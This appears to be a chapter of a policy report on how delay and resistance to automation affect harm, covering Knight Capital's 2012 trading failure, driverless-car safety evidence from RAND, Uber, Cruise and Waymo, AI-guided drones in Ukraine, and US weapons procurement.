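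The eighth server still held code for Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg split customers' orders into smaller ones and was originally designed to stop once it had bought or sold enough shares. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted those shares and did not retest Power Peg. The new code reused the signal that had switched Power Peg on. When customers' orders arrived with that signal, the eighth server began sending orders to the market with no instruction to stop.

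Knight's staff had a chance to catch the error. From 8:01 that morning an internal system sent them 97 e-mails that mentioned Power Peg, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. Staff then tried to repair the system while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated Power Peg on those servers as well.

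In 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. It bought about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares, sold short about $3.15 billion more, and lost more than $460 million. The account where these trades accumulated had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected the limit to any system that could block an order.

Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first case under the pre-trade rule. The SEC found that a simple second check of the new code could have prevented the episode. The rule was well suited to preventing this kind of failure, but Knight had mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without asking what would happen if the order router malfunctioned. Every firm covered by a designed safeguard has to build and maintain it, whereas the old floor was slow without any such effort.

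### What the slow floor could and could not prevent

Knight made more trades in 45 minutes than all markets combined made in NYSE-listed stocks on an average day in 2005. A firm could not have made Knight's mistake on a manual floor, where a person had to take part in each trade and would soon have asked why the same order kept coming back. The floor's slowness was an accidental safeguard in this case, because members did not keep the floor to guard against software errors.

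The specialists' power to slow trading was much less useful against panic. They were at their posts in 1987, and the market still had its worst day. Computer-driven selling contributed to that crash, so it was not a pure test of human trading. But its losses lasted far longer than those of the Flash Crash, which mostly disappeared the same afternoon.

Whether the safeguard was worthwhile depends on how it affected trading costs. If automation saved investors a tenth of a cent per share, then at the 2009 volume of 5.9 billion shares a day, it would take about 78 trading days for the savings to exceed Knight's entire loss. If automation instead raised costs by a tenth of a cent per share, investors would lose the same amount. The 2003 and 2006 studies of the NYSE suggest opposite effects, so it remains uncertain whether the exchange's delay in automating raised or lowered investors' costs overall.

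The delay did not give the exchange a safer system to adopt. Stocks listed on Nasdaq, its main rival, had traded electronically for more than a decade before the Flash Crash, but that experience had not led to a common pause for single stocks or an effective check on a firm like Knight. Regulators and firms learned what those safeguards had to do from the failures of 2010 and 2012. The floor's resistance prevented some runaway errors while it lasted, but it mostly postponed the danger until the NYSE joined a fast, connected market that still lacked adequate safeguards.

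## Driverless cars: what waiting costs and what haste costs

Delay in automating the trading floor could at worst cost investors money. Resistance to driverless cars keeps people driving, and more than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. If driverless cars are safer than human drivers, that resistance may cause more deaths than it prevents.

### The RAND model

In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, tried to estimate the harm caused by delaying driverless cars. Their report, *The Enemy of Good*, compares allowing sales once the cars are 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 percent safer.

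Kalra and Groves's model, described in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (2017), estimates road deaths year by year, with and without driverless cars. The user has to supply the assumptions: how fast total driving grows, how much safer ordinary cars become, when driverless cars arrive and how quickly they spread, how much extra travel they encourage, how safe they are at first and later, and whether owners can upgrade old ones. The model does not predict any of these. Kalra and Groves ran it on 500 combinations of assumptions, and RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of them in detail.

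| RAND's two scenarios | Release when slightly safer | Release when nearly perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release, compared with human drivers | 10% safer | Nearly perfect |
| Cars become nearly perfect (about 90% safer) | 2035 | Before release |
| Cars account for 80% of miles driven | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Early release saves 520,000 more lives, even though buyers in the second scenario adopt the cars faster. Over the long term, early release saves more lives in all 500 scenarios. RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse was president of Nuro, a driverless-vehicle company, at the time, and said that he had no influence on the work.

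A rough calculation shows that most of the difference comes from the starting date. If road deaths without driverless cars stayed level, and the cars' share of traffic and their safety both rose in straight lines between RAND's dates, early release would prevent the equivalent of about 21 years of road deaths by 2070 and late release about 11, close to RAND's ratio. Only 1.4 of those 21 years would come before 2035, while the cars are still improving. The rest would come later, when early release has put many more nearly perfect cars on the road.

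The late start depends on Kalra and Groves's assumption that cars would improve mainly by driving many miles in varied conditions. If so, a regulator who insisted on near perfection would have to wait a long time for it. They found that waiting could match early release only if the cars improved quickly without widespread deployment, and they thought this implausible.

A backlash could reverse the result. Kalra warned that public anger over a crash, even one caused by a relatively safe car, "could grind the industry to a halt", and thought the best policy probably lay between the two extremes. In the rough calculation, early release loses all of its advantage if a backlash cuts adoption to zero soon after launch and keeps it there for about 15 years.

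Releasing cars once they are 10 percent safer is also difficult in practice, because someone first has to establish that they are. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* (2017) mentions earlier research that found that proving a car's safety by test driving could take decades. Neither RAND scenario covers a company that puts cars on the road while they are still more dangerous than human drivers.

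### Uber in Tempe

In December 2016 California revoked the registrations of 16 Uber test cars because the company refused to apply for a testing permit. Uber moved its cars to Arizona, where the governor welcomed them. On the night of 18 March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, near Phoenix, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road.

The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and each time it discarded the record of her movement that it needed to predict her path. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians away from a crosswalk.

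Uber had weakened its safeguards in several ways. Its engineers had added a one-second delay before emergency braking to keep false alarms from triggering the brakes. They had also set the Volvo's own automatic braking to switch off whenever the computer was driving. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one, and on the night of the crash the operator was streaming a television show on a phone.

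Arizona suspended Uber's testing. The company did not run its cars in self-driving mode on public roads for nine months, and it sold its driverless unit in 2020. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

### Cruise in San Francisco

In August 2023 a California commission allowed two competing companies, Cruise and Waymo, to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Cruise was a subsidiary of General Motors, and Waymo began as Google's self-driving project. City officials, the fire department and members of the public had objected. *Understanding and addressing the resistance towards autonomous vehicles (AVs)* (2023) analysed the public's comments, which described cars that behaved erratically, broke traffic rules and got into conflicts with other road users. Within days of the decision a Cruise car collided with a fire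 engine, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) asked the company to halve its fleet.

On 2 October a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. Cruise had programmed its cars to pull over after a side impact, so the car dragged her about 20 feet towards the kerb. She survived with serious injuries.

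Cruise made matters worse by not telling regulators plainly about the dragging. The DMV suspended its driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise then stopped driverless service nationwide, its chief executive resigned, and it cut about a quarter of its workforce. It later admitted to submitting a false report to federal investigators. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

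These two crashes do not show how often either company's cars crash. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from an insurer-funded research institute, counted 50 Cruise crashes between 2021 and 2024 that a person would probably have reported to the police. The researchers could not calculate Cruise's crash rate because the company had not published its mileage.

Neither crash stopped the industry, though RAND had feared one might. The damage fell mainly on the companies responsible. *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (2023) argues that deaths like Herzberg's damage public trust and can slow or stall adoption, but Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix two years after the Tempe crash and kept expanding after Cruise collapsed. A regulator, not passengers, took Cruise off the road, so its collapse is weak evidence that markets punish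 unsafe AI.

### Waymo's slower expansion

Waymo first offered driverless rides to the public 11 years after Google started the project in 2009. It reached San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and Austin in 2024. By November 2026 it was operating in 15 cities. Before expanding, it tests on closed courses and then in phases on public roads (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

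Waymo's caution was deliberate, so it was not an accidental safeguard. The company also had a wealthy parent and possibly better technology, which makes it impossible to say how much of its better record comes from its slower pace.

Waymo regularly publishes a report that compares its cars with human drivers. The newest edition covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

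| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

Over that distance, average drivers would have had about 58 crashes with a serious injury or death, while Waymo had about 3. The figures include crashes regardless of who was at fault. The largest gain was at intersections, where Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, compared with the 404 predicted from the benchmark.

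The human benchmark comes from police records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, because dense areas have more crashes. It also adjusts the human injury rate upward, since drivers fail to report an estimated 32 percent of injury crashes to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent instead of 82. Waymo doesn't correct the other two outcomes for underreporting, which probably makes human drivers look safer than they are.

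One objection is that the average driver is a poor standard, because the average includes drunk and exhausted people, some of them in old cars. A robotaxi replaces a taxi or an Uber, so professional drivers would be a closer comparison, but no public data allows it. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) accepts that Waymo does better than people and still calls the human standard unlivable. This is a good reason to demand more of Waymo, but it doesn't justify keeping its passengers in the cars of average drivers.

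The choice of roads is a more serious problem. The five areas have hardly any snow, and Waymo cannot adjust the benchmark for the time of day. The comparison also leaves out dangerous behaviour that has not yet hurt anyone, such as blocking an ambulance. Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* describes Waymo's cars driving past stopped school buses in Austin and Atlanta. The company recalled its software to fix the fault, but officials in Austin later reported more incidents.

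The comparison also doesn't show how many deaths Waymo prevents, which is what RAND's model counts. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, so at the 2016 death toll roughly one person dies for every 86 million miles. At that rate, about three people would die over the whole distance Waymo has driven, too few to show a difference reliably.

The IIHS study is important because Waymo has an interest in the result. It covered about 50 million driverless miles in four cities up to 2024 and found 68 percent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers had. The reduction in injury crashes was 81 percent, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. Results varied by city, from 76 percent fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35 percent fewer in San Francisco and 4 percent more in Austin, where the sample was small. The overall figure is less certain than the one for injuries because the researchers had to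 judge which of Waymo's minor collisions a person would have reported.

### Who was resisting in late 2026

On 11 November 2026 California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". On 5 November three of them had driven into a closed construction zone on Highway 101, and on 6 November another had tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Waymo had already stopped freeway rides in May because its cars were driving into construction zones, and had reported more than a dozen such cases to federal regulators, according to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

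Waymo replied that nobody was hurt on Highway 101, and also suspended its freeway service in other states. Its crash record was weak evidence of freeway safety because its benchmark excludes freeways. The ban is a designed safeguard. It still allows Waymo to drive on city streets, and it will end if Waymo shows that its cars can reliably handle construction zones and emergency vehicles on freeways.

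San Diego officials also had safety complaints. In September, the city council asked for more safeguards after months of news about driverless taxis getting in the way of first responders (Trevellyan, 2026, *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis*). In November, after the freeway ban and an incident at a trolley station, local transport officials wanted more control over where and how the cars operate (Murga, 2026, *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues*).

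Elsewhere, campaigners combined safety arguments with the defence of jobs. *Drivers' unions rally against Waymo* (Petersen, 2026) describes groups in Cambridge, Massachusetts, warning of both economic and safety risks. Supporters of an ordinance in Minneapolis made the same two arguments, according to *As Waymo test-driving continues, Minneapolis considers autonomous vehicle restrictions* (MPR News, 2026). The ordinance would require a paid human monitor in every driverless taxi. The council was due to hold a final vote on 1 October, and the mayor, who had criticised the ordinance, could veto it.

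A human monitor would protect drivers' income better than it would protect passengers. Uber's car in Tempe had a monitor on board when it struck and killed a pedestrian. IIHS warns of a similar problem with driver-assistance systems in ordinary cars, because people find supervision monotonous and stop paying attention. A monitor's wages would also take away much of the saving that makes a driverless service worth running.

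New York City has gone furthest in keeping driverless cars out. Popa (2026), in *New York City has defeated Waymo*, attributes the company's exclusion to the mayor, the taxi lobby and labour unions. The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* recounts that Mayor Zohran Mamdani let Waymo's testing permit expire and Governor Kathy Hochul withdrew a proposal to allow driverless services elsewhere in the state. Politicians who resist driverless cars have voters' support. Progressive Policy Institute's *Building Trust Through Transparency* (2026) cites a survey in which 13 percent of American drivers said they would trust a self-driving vehicle and 61 percent said they would be afraid to ride in one.

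### When resistance began to cost lives

Before about 2020, resistance to driverless cars probably caused very few deaths, because no company had one that it could have sold widely and that was known to be safer than a human driver. Resistance did not reliably prevent harm either. When California insisted on a permit, Uber moved its test cars to Arizona, which had looser rules, and one of them killed Herzberg there.

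San Francisco's objections in 2023 were right about Cruise but, on the later evidence, wrong about Waymo. If the city had kept both companies out, no Cruise car would have dragged a pedestrian along its streets that October. But Waymo has driven 82 million miles in the Bay Area, most of them since then, and by its own figures has had about 30 fewer serious crashes than average drivers would have. A blanket refusal would have blocked the careful company along with the careless one, whereas the DMV was able to distinguish between them and suspended Cruise without stopping Waymo.

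Early resistance would have given the cars time to improve only if they could get better without the public riding in them, and to a surprising extent they could. Waymo's entire driverless mileage is less than one ten-thousandth of the distance Americans drive in a single year, so its cars became much safer without the widespread deployment that Kalra and Groves thought necessary. They still had to learn on real streets, so a complete ban everywhere would have prevented much of that improvement. This is evidence for preferring a small, closely watched service to either of RAND's scenarios.

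By 2025, keeping Waymo off ordinary city streets probably did more harm than good. In a peer-reviewed comparison published that year and covering 56.7 million miles, Waymo's researchers found 79 percent fewer injury crashes than with human drivers, a figure that Claims Journal (2026) repeats. After the IIHS study of July 2026, it was hard to defend a general claim that Waymo's cars are more dangerous than human drivers on such streets. This evidence does not cover freeways or snow, nor does it cover rival companies, since IIHS found that only Waymo had published its driverless mileage.

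If Waymo's published crash rates held in a new city, keeping the company out would lead to about 31 more injury crashes, 2 of them serious, for every 10 million miles that people drove instead. This assumes that Waymo rides would replace car journeys. In New York, many would replace subway trips, so the benefit would be smaller.

Supporters of faster adoption think the true harm from delay is larger. *The utilitarian math overwhelming says we should be aggressive in robocar development* argues that driverless fleets will grow exponentially from a small start, so starting a year later would delay every later stage by about a year and lose a year's worth of the eventual savings. This is a fair argument against a national ban, but a weaker one against a single city's refusal. If Waymo has a limited number of cars, it can send those meant for New York to another city, which would get the benefit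 instead.

Critics answer that counting the lives driverless cars could save distracts from other ways to reduce road deaths. Bailey and Erickson (2019), in *Selling AI*, argue that promoters' talk of safety has largely silenced discussion of these alternatives. That may be true, but a city can redesign its streets and also allow Waymo to operate.

The Argument's *Please let the robots have this one* attributes much of the hostility to Waymo to a wider anger at AI, but taxi drivers who expect to lose work have a more direct reason. A city may decide that their livelihoods deserve protection even if that means more injuries. Safer cars will not end this opposition, because it does not depend on the crash rate.

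## Ukraine: adoption of drones under threat of defeat

An army that refuses a useful weapon may lose a war, which is a greater risk than the extra injuries a city may suffer by keeping out driverless taxis. Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022 put Ukraine's armed forces under extreme competitive pressure, and they dropped most of their institutional resistance to drones. The drones' autonomy is still limited, mainly because the technology doesn't work well enough.

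### What Ukrainian leaders resisted

Russia and Ukraine each build millions of drones a year. Most are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers by watching video from an onboard camera. Many carry explosives and detonate on impact. The defence analyst Olena Kryzhanivska told Steckler that Ukraine's most senior leaders at first resisted FPV drones, and later fibre-optic ones, because both seemed low-tech. A fibre-optic drone stays connected to its pilot by a long, thin cable, so radio jamming can't cut the link.

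Russia gained an early advantage while Ukraine's leaders hesitated to adopt drones. Units at the front then demanded them, and the leaders gave in because they would otherwise have lost more territory. The delay probably caused harm, but nobody has shown how many soldiers or how much land Ukraine lost because of it.

The resistance had nothing to do with safety, and it did not hold back autonomy, since a pilot flies both kinds of drone. Resistance to fibre-optic drones may even have encouraged autonomy. A cable and onboard software are alternative solutions to jamming, but the cable keeps a person in control until impact. An army that is slow to accept the cable therefore has more reason to want the software.

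### Approval in two weeks

Before 2022 Ukraine took one to two years on average to test and approve an unmanned system. Steckler reports that it has since cut this to as little as two weeks. Comparing an average with the fastest cases somewhat exaggerates the change, which is still very large.

Ukraine has also made it easier to add autonomy to its existing drones. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes companies selling AI as a separate module, which consists of a small chip with software and sometimes a camera. The authorities classify these modules as components in their own right, which speeds up buying them and fitting them to different drones.

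Ukraine can risk approving drones quickly because most cost less than $1,000, they carry nobody, and a unit that dislikes one model can choose another. When Steckler asked a soldier about the risk of failure, the soldier replied, "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." In October 2025 Ukraine said it was using about 9,000 drones a day, so common faults show up quickly.

Combat can also expose faults that formal tests miss. The American Switchblade, an attack drone that costs roughly $100,000, performed poorly in Ukraine because its initial testing had not prepared it for such heavy jamming. Some American firms did better once they began developing their drones on the battlefield. The Pentagon has since tried to copy Ukraine's speed.

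But this method finds only the failures that soldiers notice. If a drone drifts off course, its pilot sees the problem and can warn other units. If software mistakes a civilian van for an army truck, the drone destroys itself in the strike and jamming may already have cut the video, so the unit may never learn of the mistake. The people in the van also have no say in whether the unit keeps using the drone. Units can therefore learn whether a drone works from two weeks of testing followed by combat, but they learn little about how often it hits the wrong people.

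### What the drones do by themselves

The most important autonomous function is terminal guidance, in which software flies the last stretch to the target. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test of the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, a drone that dozens of Ukrainian units use. The pilot flew towards a car that an employee was driving, selected it on a screen, and let go of the control stick after a red flash showed that the drone had locked on. The onboard computer can fly the last 500 metres by itself, so jamming at that point no longer matters.

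A person chose the target in this test, and the machine only had to keep following it, as with the US Navy's Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile, but the price has fallen. The Fourth Law, which makes the Lupynis, sells its guidance modules for $300 each.

Target recognition comes earlier in the flight. A neural network trained on combat footage picks out vehicles, tanks and aircraft in the camera image. CSIS found that the usual recognition range in combat had risen from 300 metres to about one kilometre, and to two in good conditions. Companies train small models on small image sets because such models run on cheap chips and engineers can retrain them quickly when the enemy changes its camouflage.

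Software that detects targets at longer range helps the operator but can weaken the operator's check on it. Мартищенко (2026), in *«Знайшов – уразив»* ("Found it, hit it"), quotes praise for software that marks a target a kilometre away, when the operator may not see it. An operator who approves such a target relies on the software's classification, much as the Patriot crew relied on their system's when they fired on the British Tornado in 2003.

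Drones also need to navigate when jamming blocks satellite signals. Some estimate their position by measuring their own movements, and others compare the ground below with stored images. Image comparison works best for aircraft that fly high enough for their view to resemble satellite pictures. Low-flying FPV drones have no equivalent set of images, and the method works poorly in bad visibility.

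### How much AI improved the hit rate

In the best-known estimate of this autonomy's effect, CSIS found that autonomous navigation, including the final approach, raised the share of drones that successfully engaged their targets from about 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent. Units could often destroy a target with one or two drones instead of eight or nine.

These figures come from a study based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, some of whom sell the technology, rather than from a trial that gave similar pilots similar targets with and without AI. The standard of success was also loose. Ukrainian forces expected a drone to strike within a "reasonable radius" rather than at an exact point, so a drone that explodes near a tank may count as a success without stopping the tank.

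The estimate also dates from March 2025, and Russia has had time to adapt since then. Both armies use decoys, smoke and heat-masking cloaks. Steckler's August 2026 study still relied on the CSIS figures, and NPR's report two months later gave no new hit rate.

Still, the modules could be worth buying even if the estimate is wrong. If a drone costs $700 and 15 percent of drones hit their targets, each hit costs about $4,700. If a $300 module raises the hit rate to 75 percent, each hit costs about $1,300. The module would pay for itself even if it raised the hit rate only to 22 percent, so few armies would wait for better evidence before buying it.

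Even so, Ukraine started small in 2024, when it began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5 percent of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, told Breaking Defense (2025) that the military wanted at least half of the drones it bought in 2025 to have AI guidance. That is an estimate of the military's goal and does not show how many AI-guided drones it bought.

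### What urgency could not remove

The war quickly weakened the institutional barriers to drones. Approval became faster, and leaders accepted weapons they had once looked down on. The remaining barriers were technical and harder to remove, because orders and fear of defeat could not make the software more reliable.

Recognising a tank is much easier than judging whether to attack it. A drone's software may have to tell a working vehicle from a wreck, or a soldier from a civilian, through dust and smoke. Steckler reports that the best object-detection models that run on small onboard computers perform roughly 30 percent worse than their laboratory versions. Extra sensors would help, but they add too much weight and use too much power for a cheap drone. Fitting the software to many different airframes, some of them handmade, also takes hours of engineering work. China has also banned the sale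 of key drone parts to Ukraine.

Pilots also remain necessary. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone operators in 2025 and kept recruiting. Soldiers told Steckler that an FPV pilot needs about three months to become minimally effective, while CSIS found that people could learn to use the autonomous features in as little as 30 minutes to a day. Both can be true because terminal guidance makes only the last few hundred metres easier, and someone still has to fly the drone there and find a worthwhile target.

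Operations that look autonomous often depend on human pilots. In December 2024 Ukraine attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi without infantry, using dozens of ground robots and FPV drones that people controlled remotely. Keeping infantry out of danger is the military's main reason for wanting unmanned systems, and the attack did this without letting machines choose whom to kill.

CSIS reported that people still decided whether to attack, and that Ukraine wanted to keep it that way while automating nearly everything else. But CSIS attributed the absence of full autonomy mainly to immature technology. Ukraine also had no legal or policy definition of an autonomous weapon. Human control therefore rested largely on custom and on people still doing the job better than machines.

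Delay caused by immature technology isn't institutional resistance, but it can still protect people until the hardware improves. This delay has therefore probably postponed any harm from autonomous targeting rather than prevented it, although better target recognition should reduce mistakes once armies widely use drones that target autonomously.

### Drones that chose their own targets

Drones have reportedly already attacked without a person choosing the target. In New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026), a senior figure in Ukraine's defence industry described a test about two years earlier in which ten drones flew towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy anything they found. They had no video link, so nobody could watch or stop them. Piloted drones later inspected the area, and the testers concluded that the ten had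 hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck", according to Tom's Hardware.

Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) calls the test a one-off and adds the caution "if true". The story rests on one industry figure's account, and the testers inferred the deaths afterwards. If it is accurate, experts describing the war in early 2025 were unaware of an important event. GZERO Media's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* presented Bondar's view that "killer robots" were not yet on the battlefield, but the test had probably already happened by then. If such a test could go unreported for two years, the lack of other reports is weak evidence that there were no other tests.

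The first reported civilian deaths came on 6 July 2026. A small winged Russian drone was heading for a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia when it hit a wall and exploded, killing three people, the youngest of them 19, according to CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026). The New York Times first reported on the drone's AI system in August. Ukrainian investigators examined wreckage from this and several other attacks and believe it proves that Russia lets AI choose the final target, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026). *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that they found a small Nvidia computer and unencrypted object-recognition software in the wreckage.

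Wreckage can show what a drone was able to do, but less easily whether the software or an operator chose the target on a particular flight. The investigators also work for one side in the war, and the many press reports add little confirmation because they repeat the same newspaper's findings. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) notes that operators had directed the aircraft, so people were involved in at least part of the attack.

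Even if the investigators are right about the software, it is unclear how much autonomy contributed to the deaths. The drone killed people after hitting a wall, which may have been a failure of navigation rather than of recognition. And if Russia meant to attack a petrol station in a city, a piloted drone could have killed civilians there too.

There is even less evidence about friendly fire. Steckler describes frequent friendly fire at the front and hundreds of systems interfering with one another's radio signals. This is a problem of crowded airspace and frequencies, and Steckler does not link it to software choosing the wrong target. Oleksandr Syrskyi, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, said in August 2025 that AI was in use almost everywhere but "can make mistakes". Without a count of those mistakes, nobody can say whether AI-guided strikes are more or less dangerous to civilians and friendly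 troops than human-piloted ones.

Experts disagree about how common autonomous weapons already are. Blanchard writes in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* that they cause casualties in Ukraine every day. A programmer with Ukraine's National Guard told Euromaidan Press in *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* that only "task-level autonomy", such as tracking and terminal guidance, exists so far. Blanchard defines autonomous weapons as ones that identify their own targets, and the public evidence for daily use of those is weak. The claim is plausible if it includes drones that fly themselves to a target a pilot has chosen.

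### How each side drives the other

Russia's early lead in fibre-optic drones pushed Ukraine to adopt them, and both armies now put AI on drones to get past each other's jamming. Each army can study the other's drones by collecting the wreckage. CSIS reported that an enemy can copy a drone's hardware within weeks, so Ukrainian companies encrypt their software to slow copying.

Export controls have not kept the necessary computers out of Russia. The Nvidia model in the Zaporizhzhia drone is not sold in Russia, but Ruberry (2026) notes in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* that resale markets supply it. Steckler reports that Ukrainian drones use processors from the same family.

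Each army therefore has good reason to expect that holding back would not slow the other. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, warned in 2026 that AI could be leading battlefield decisions as soon as 2027. After the Flash Crash, American regulators could make every stock market pause at once, but no authority has that power over two armies at war. After more than a decade of talks at the United Nations, governments have not fully agreed on what an autonomous weapon is. They were due to vote at the end of 2026 on whether to continue the talks, start negotiating a treaty or abandon the effort.

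## Pentagon procurement and testing, and their loosening since 2025

Ukraine sped up its weapons approvals because it was losing territory. The United States faces no such threat, but since 2025 it has dismantled parts of its system for buying weapons and cut back the office that independently checks whether they work. The old system was often too slow, and soldiers died waiting for equipment. It also kept some faulty weapons out of service until engineers fixed them.

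### How a weapon reaches a unit

An American weapon usually starts as a written requirement describing what a service such as the Army needs to be able to do. Until 2025, officials from across the armed forces then reviewed the requirements for large programmes through the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS). Congress provides the money, and a programme office hires a manufacturer, which builds and tests prototypes. Operational testing comes next. Units then have to train with the weapon, and the services have to write doctrine, the official guidance on how to fight with it.

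Any of these steps can add years. When Jack Shanahan was setting up the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, a House committee demanded a line-by-line account of the money, although the centre needed room to experiment. Shanahan told Steckler that the meeting felt like being "punched in the face for 30 minutes". Officials also add new rules after each failed or overpriced programme, and staff learn that compliance matters more than speed.

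Testing takes up a large share of development costs. Steckler cites a RAND estimate of 21 percent for fixed-wing aircraft and 15 percent for guided weapons. It is harder to say how much delay testing causes, because a failed test often reveals a problem that would have held up the weapon anyway. The Army's THAAD missile defence system, for example, began testing in 1995 and failed repeatedly. Its manufacturer, Lockheed, told Congress that the causes were rushed development and poor quality control. The first THAAD system entered service in 2008, 16 years after the contract.

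Long testing doesn't guarantee a good result. In 2012 the Navy ordered the MQ-8C Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, to meet an urgent request. It flew a year later, but the Pentagon did not clear it for operations until 2019. Accidents grounded it for months in 2020, and the Navy decided to give it up in 2024. Nobody knows how many more accidents an earlier release would have caused.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, thinks caution at the start can save time later. Its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that the Pentagon was still struggling to deliver technology quickly and within budget, and suggested that requiring mature technologies could make rapid delivery possible.

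### Late vehicles and hurried weapons

The mine-resistant vehicles that reached Iraq and Afghanistan years late are the clearest case of procurement delay causing deaths. Roadside bombs were killing soldiers in the vehicles they already had, and commanders had urgently requested better ones.

Rushing equipment into service has also killed people. The M-16 rifle failed marines in Vietnam after a rushed introduction. During the Second World War, manufacturers began producing the B-29 bomber before testing was complete, and engine problems destroyed more B-29s than the enemy did. In the early 2000s the Army issued soldiers with untested body armour. These cases show that equipment can be urgently needed and still not be ready. They don't prove that the Army should have held back the B-29, because crews would have had to keep flying older bombers in the meantime.

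The American attack drone LUCAS suggests that moving fast is safer when similar weapons have already been used in war. Its maker, SpektreWorks, won a $30 million contract in the summer of 2025, and the drone was in combat less than a year later. Engineers had copied it from Iran's Shahed, which Russia had already used in huge numbers against Ukraine. The United States could move quickly partly because other countries had already learned how to use that kind of drone, but there would be no such experience with an autonomous weapon that chose targets in a new way.

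### The Apache and the Shadow

The Army's attempt to pair Apache helicopters with Shadow drones began with a success. In 2006 a unit in Iraq called Task Force ODIN paired Apaches with several kinds of drone. A.T. Ball, who commanded the aviation brigade involved, estimated that this raised the share of successful missions from 80 percent to as much as 95. An Apache pilot who took part told Steckler it felt like "the future of warfare".

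ODIN's crews constantly changed their hardware and software, and gave each aircraft whatever job suited the mission. The Army did not copy this approach when it was retiring its old scout helicopters in 2014. It filled the gap with the Shadow, which was familiar and already compatible with the Apache, and treated the drone as an extra sensor for the helicopter pilot. One officer in the first squadron to deploy with the pairing said the aim was to give Shadow operators a "gun pilot mentality".

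This resistance was unusual because the Army bought the drones and then fitted them into its existing habits. Culture explains only part of the failure. Jim Lollar, a former Shadow operator, said infantry units had found the drone a "valued asset" for watching the ground, while aviation units saw it as "just a liability". Unlike the aviation units, the infantry did not need it to keep up with an Apache in bad weather.

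Once the Army had committed to the pairing, it found the idea hard to abandon. Officers earned promotion by persisting and reporting success, and junior leaders had no good way to report that the pairing did not work. In 2021 the Army named Steckler's own squadron its top aviation battalion, partly for its commitment to the pairing. The Army was still publishing papers praising the pairing in 2024, months after announcing that the programme would end. By then the project had used hundreds of millions of dollars and millions of hours of work.

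Units that deployed to combat limited the damage by leaving their Shadow drones at home. Their crews had used the drone and knew its faults, so their refusal to take it was better informed than the Army's decision to adopt it. Senior officers who resist a new machine before anyone has used it don't have that knowledge.

### Replicator

In 2023 the Biden administration started a programme called Replicator to get around slow procurement and deliver several thousand cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. By the deadline in August 2025, it had delivered only hundreds, most of them Switchblades, an attack drone that had struggled with jamming in Ukraine. For the price of one Switchblade, Ukraine could buy about 100 of its own small drones.

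Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, decided to fund Replicator from the services' existing budgets to avoid "new bureaucracy". The services then insisted on their existing types of contract, and a committee of officers from each service chose the drones. One office handled the Switchblade aircraft and another handled its warhead. Units received the new drones without any doctrine for using them.

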